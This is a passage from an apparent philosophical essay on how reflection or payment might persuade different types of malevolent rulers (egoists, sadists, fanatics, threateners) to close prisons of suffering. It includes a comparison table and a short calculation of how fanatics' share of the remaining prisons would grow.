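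These arguments don't show how often anyone would carry out a threat. Torturing prisoners after the target has refused the demand uses resources and makes enemies, and its only benefit is to make later threats more believable. A legal system that punished extortion might prevent most of it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that such a system would be stable or that everyone would agree to it.

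### Which rulers would change course

The prospects depend on why the ruler wants the prison:

| Type of ruler | Effect of better information and reflection | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist who uses the prison to gain money or obedience | May show him a cheaper way to get them | Likely to work |
| Sadist who regrets his sadism | Likely to remove the aim | Likely to work |
| Sadist who endorses his sadism | Little effect | May work if he wants other things too |
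| Retributivist who is open to evidence | May free many prisoners | May fail if he thinks justice is not for sale |
| Committed fanatic | Little effect, because he rejects the process | Unlikely to work |
| Threatener | Little effect, because he is not mistaken about what he wants | Works once, but encourages more threats |

These judgements are about types, and a real ruler may combine several. A sadist who justified his cruelty with an ideology might refuse a payment because accepting it would show that he had never cared about justice. Althaus and his co-authors think most malevolent people are self-centred enough in their wishes to be bought off, while fanatics' wishes are more principled and more ambitious. That seems reasonable, though nobody has tested how large an offer a real sadist would refuse.

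Reflection and payment could close many prisons and still leave the worst ones open. Suppose egoists and sadists run 90 prisons and committed fanatics run ten. If reflection and payment closed 80 of the 90 but none of the fanatics' ten, 20 prisons would remain, and the fanatics' share would rise from 10% to 50%. Their prisons might also be the largest, since a fanatic can want people he will never see to suffer.
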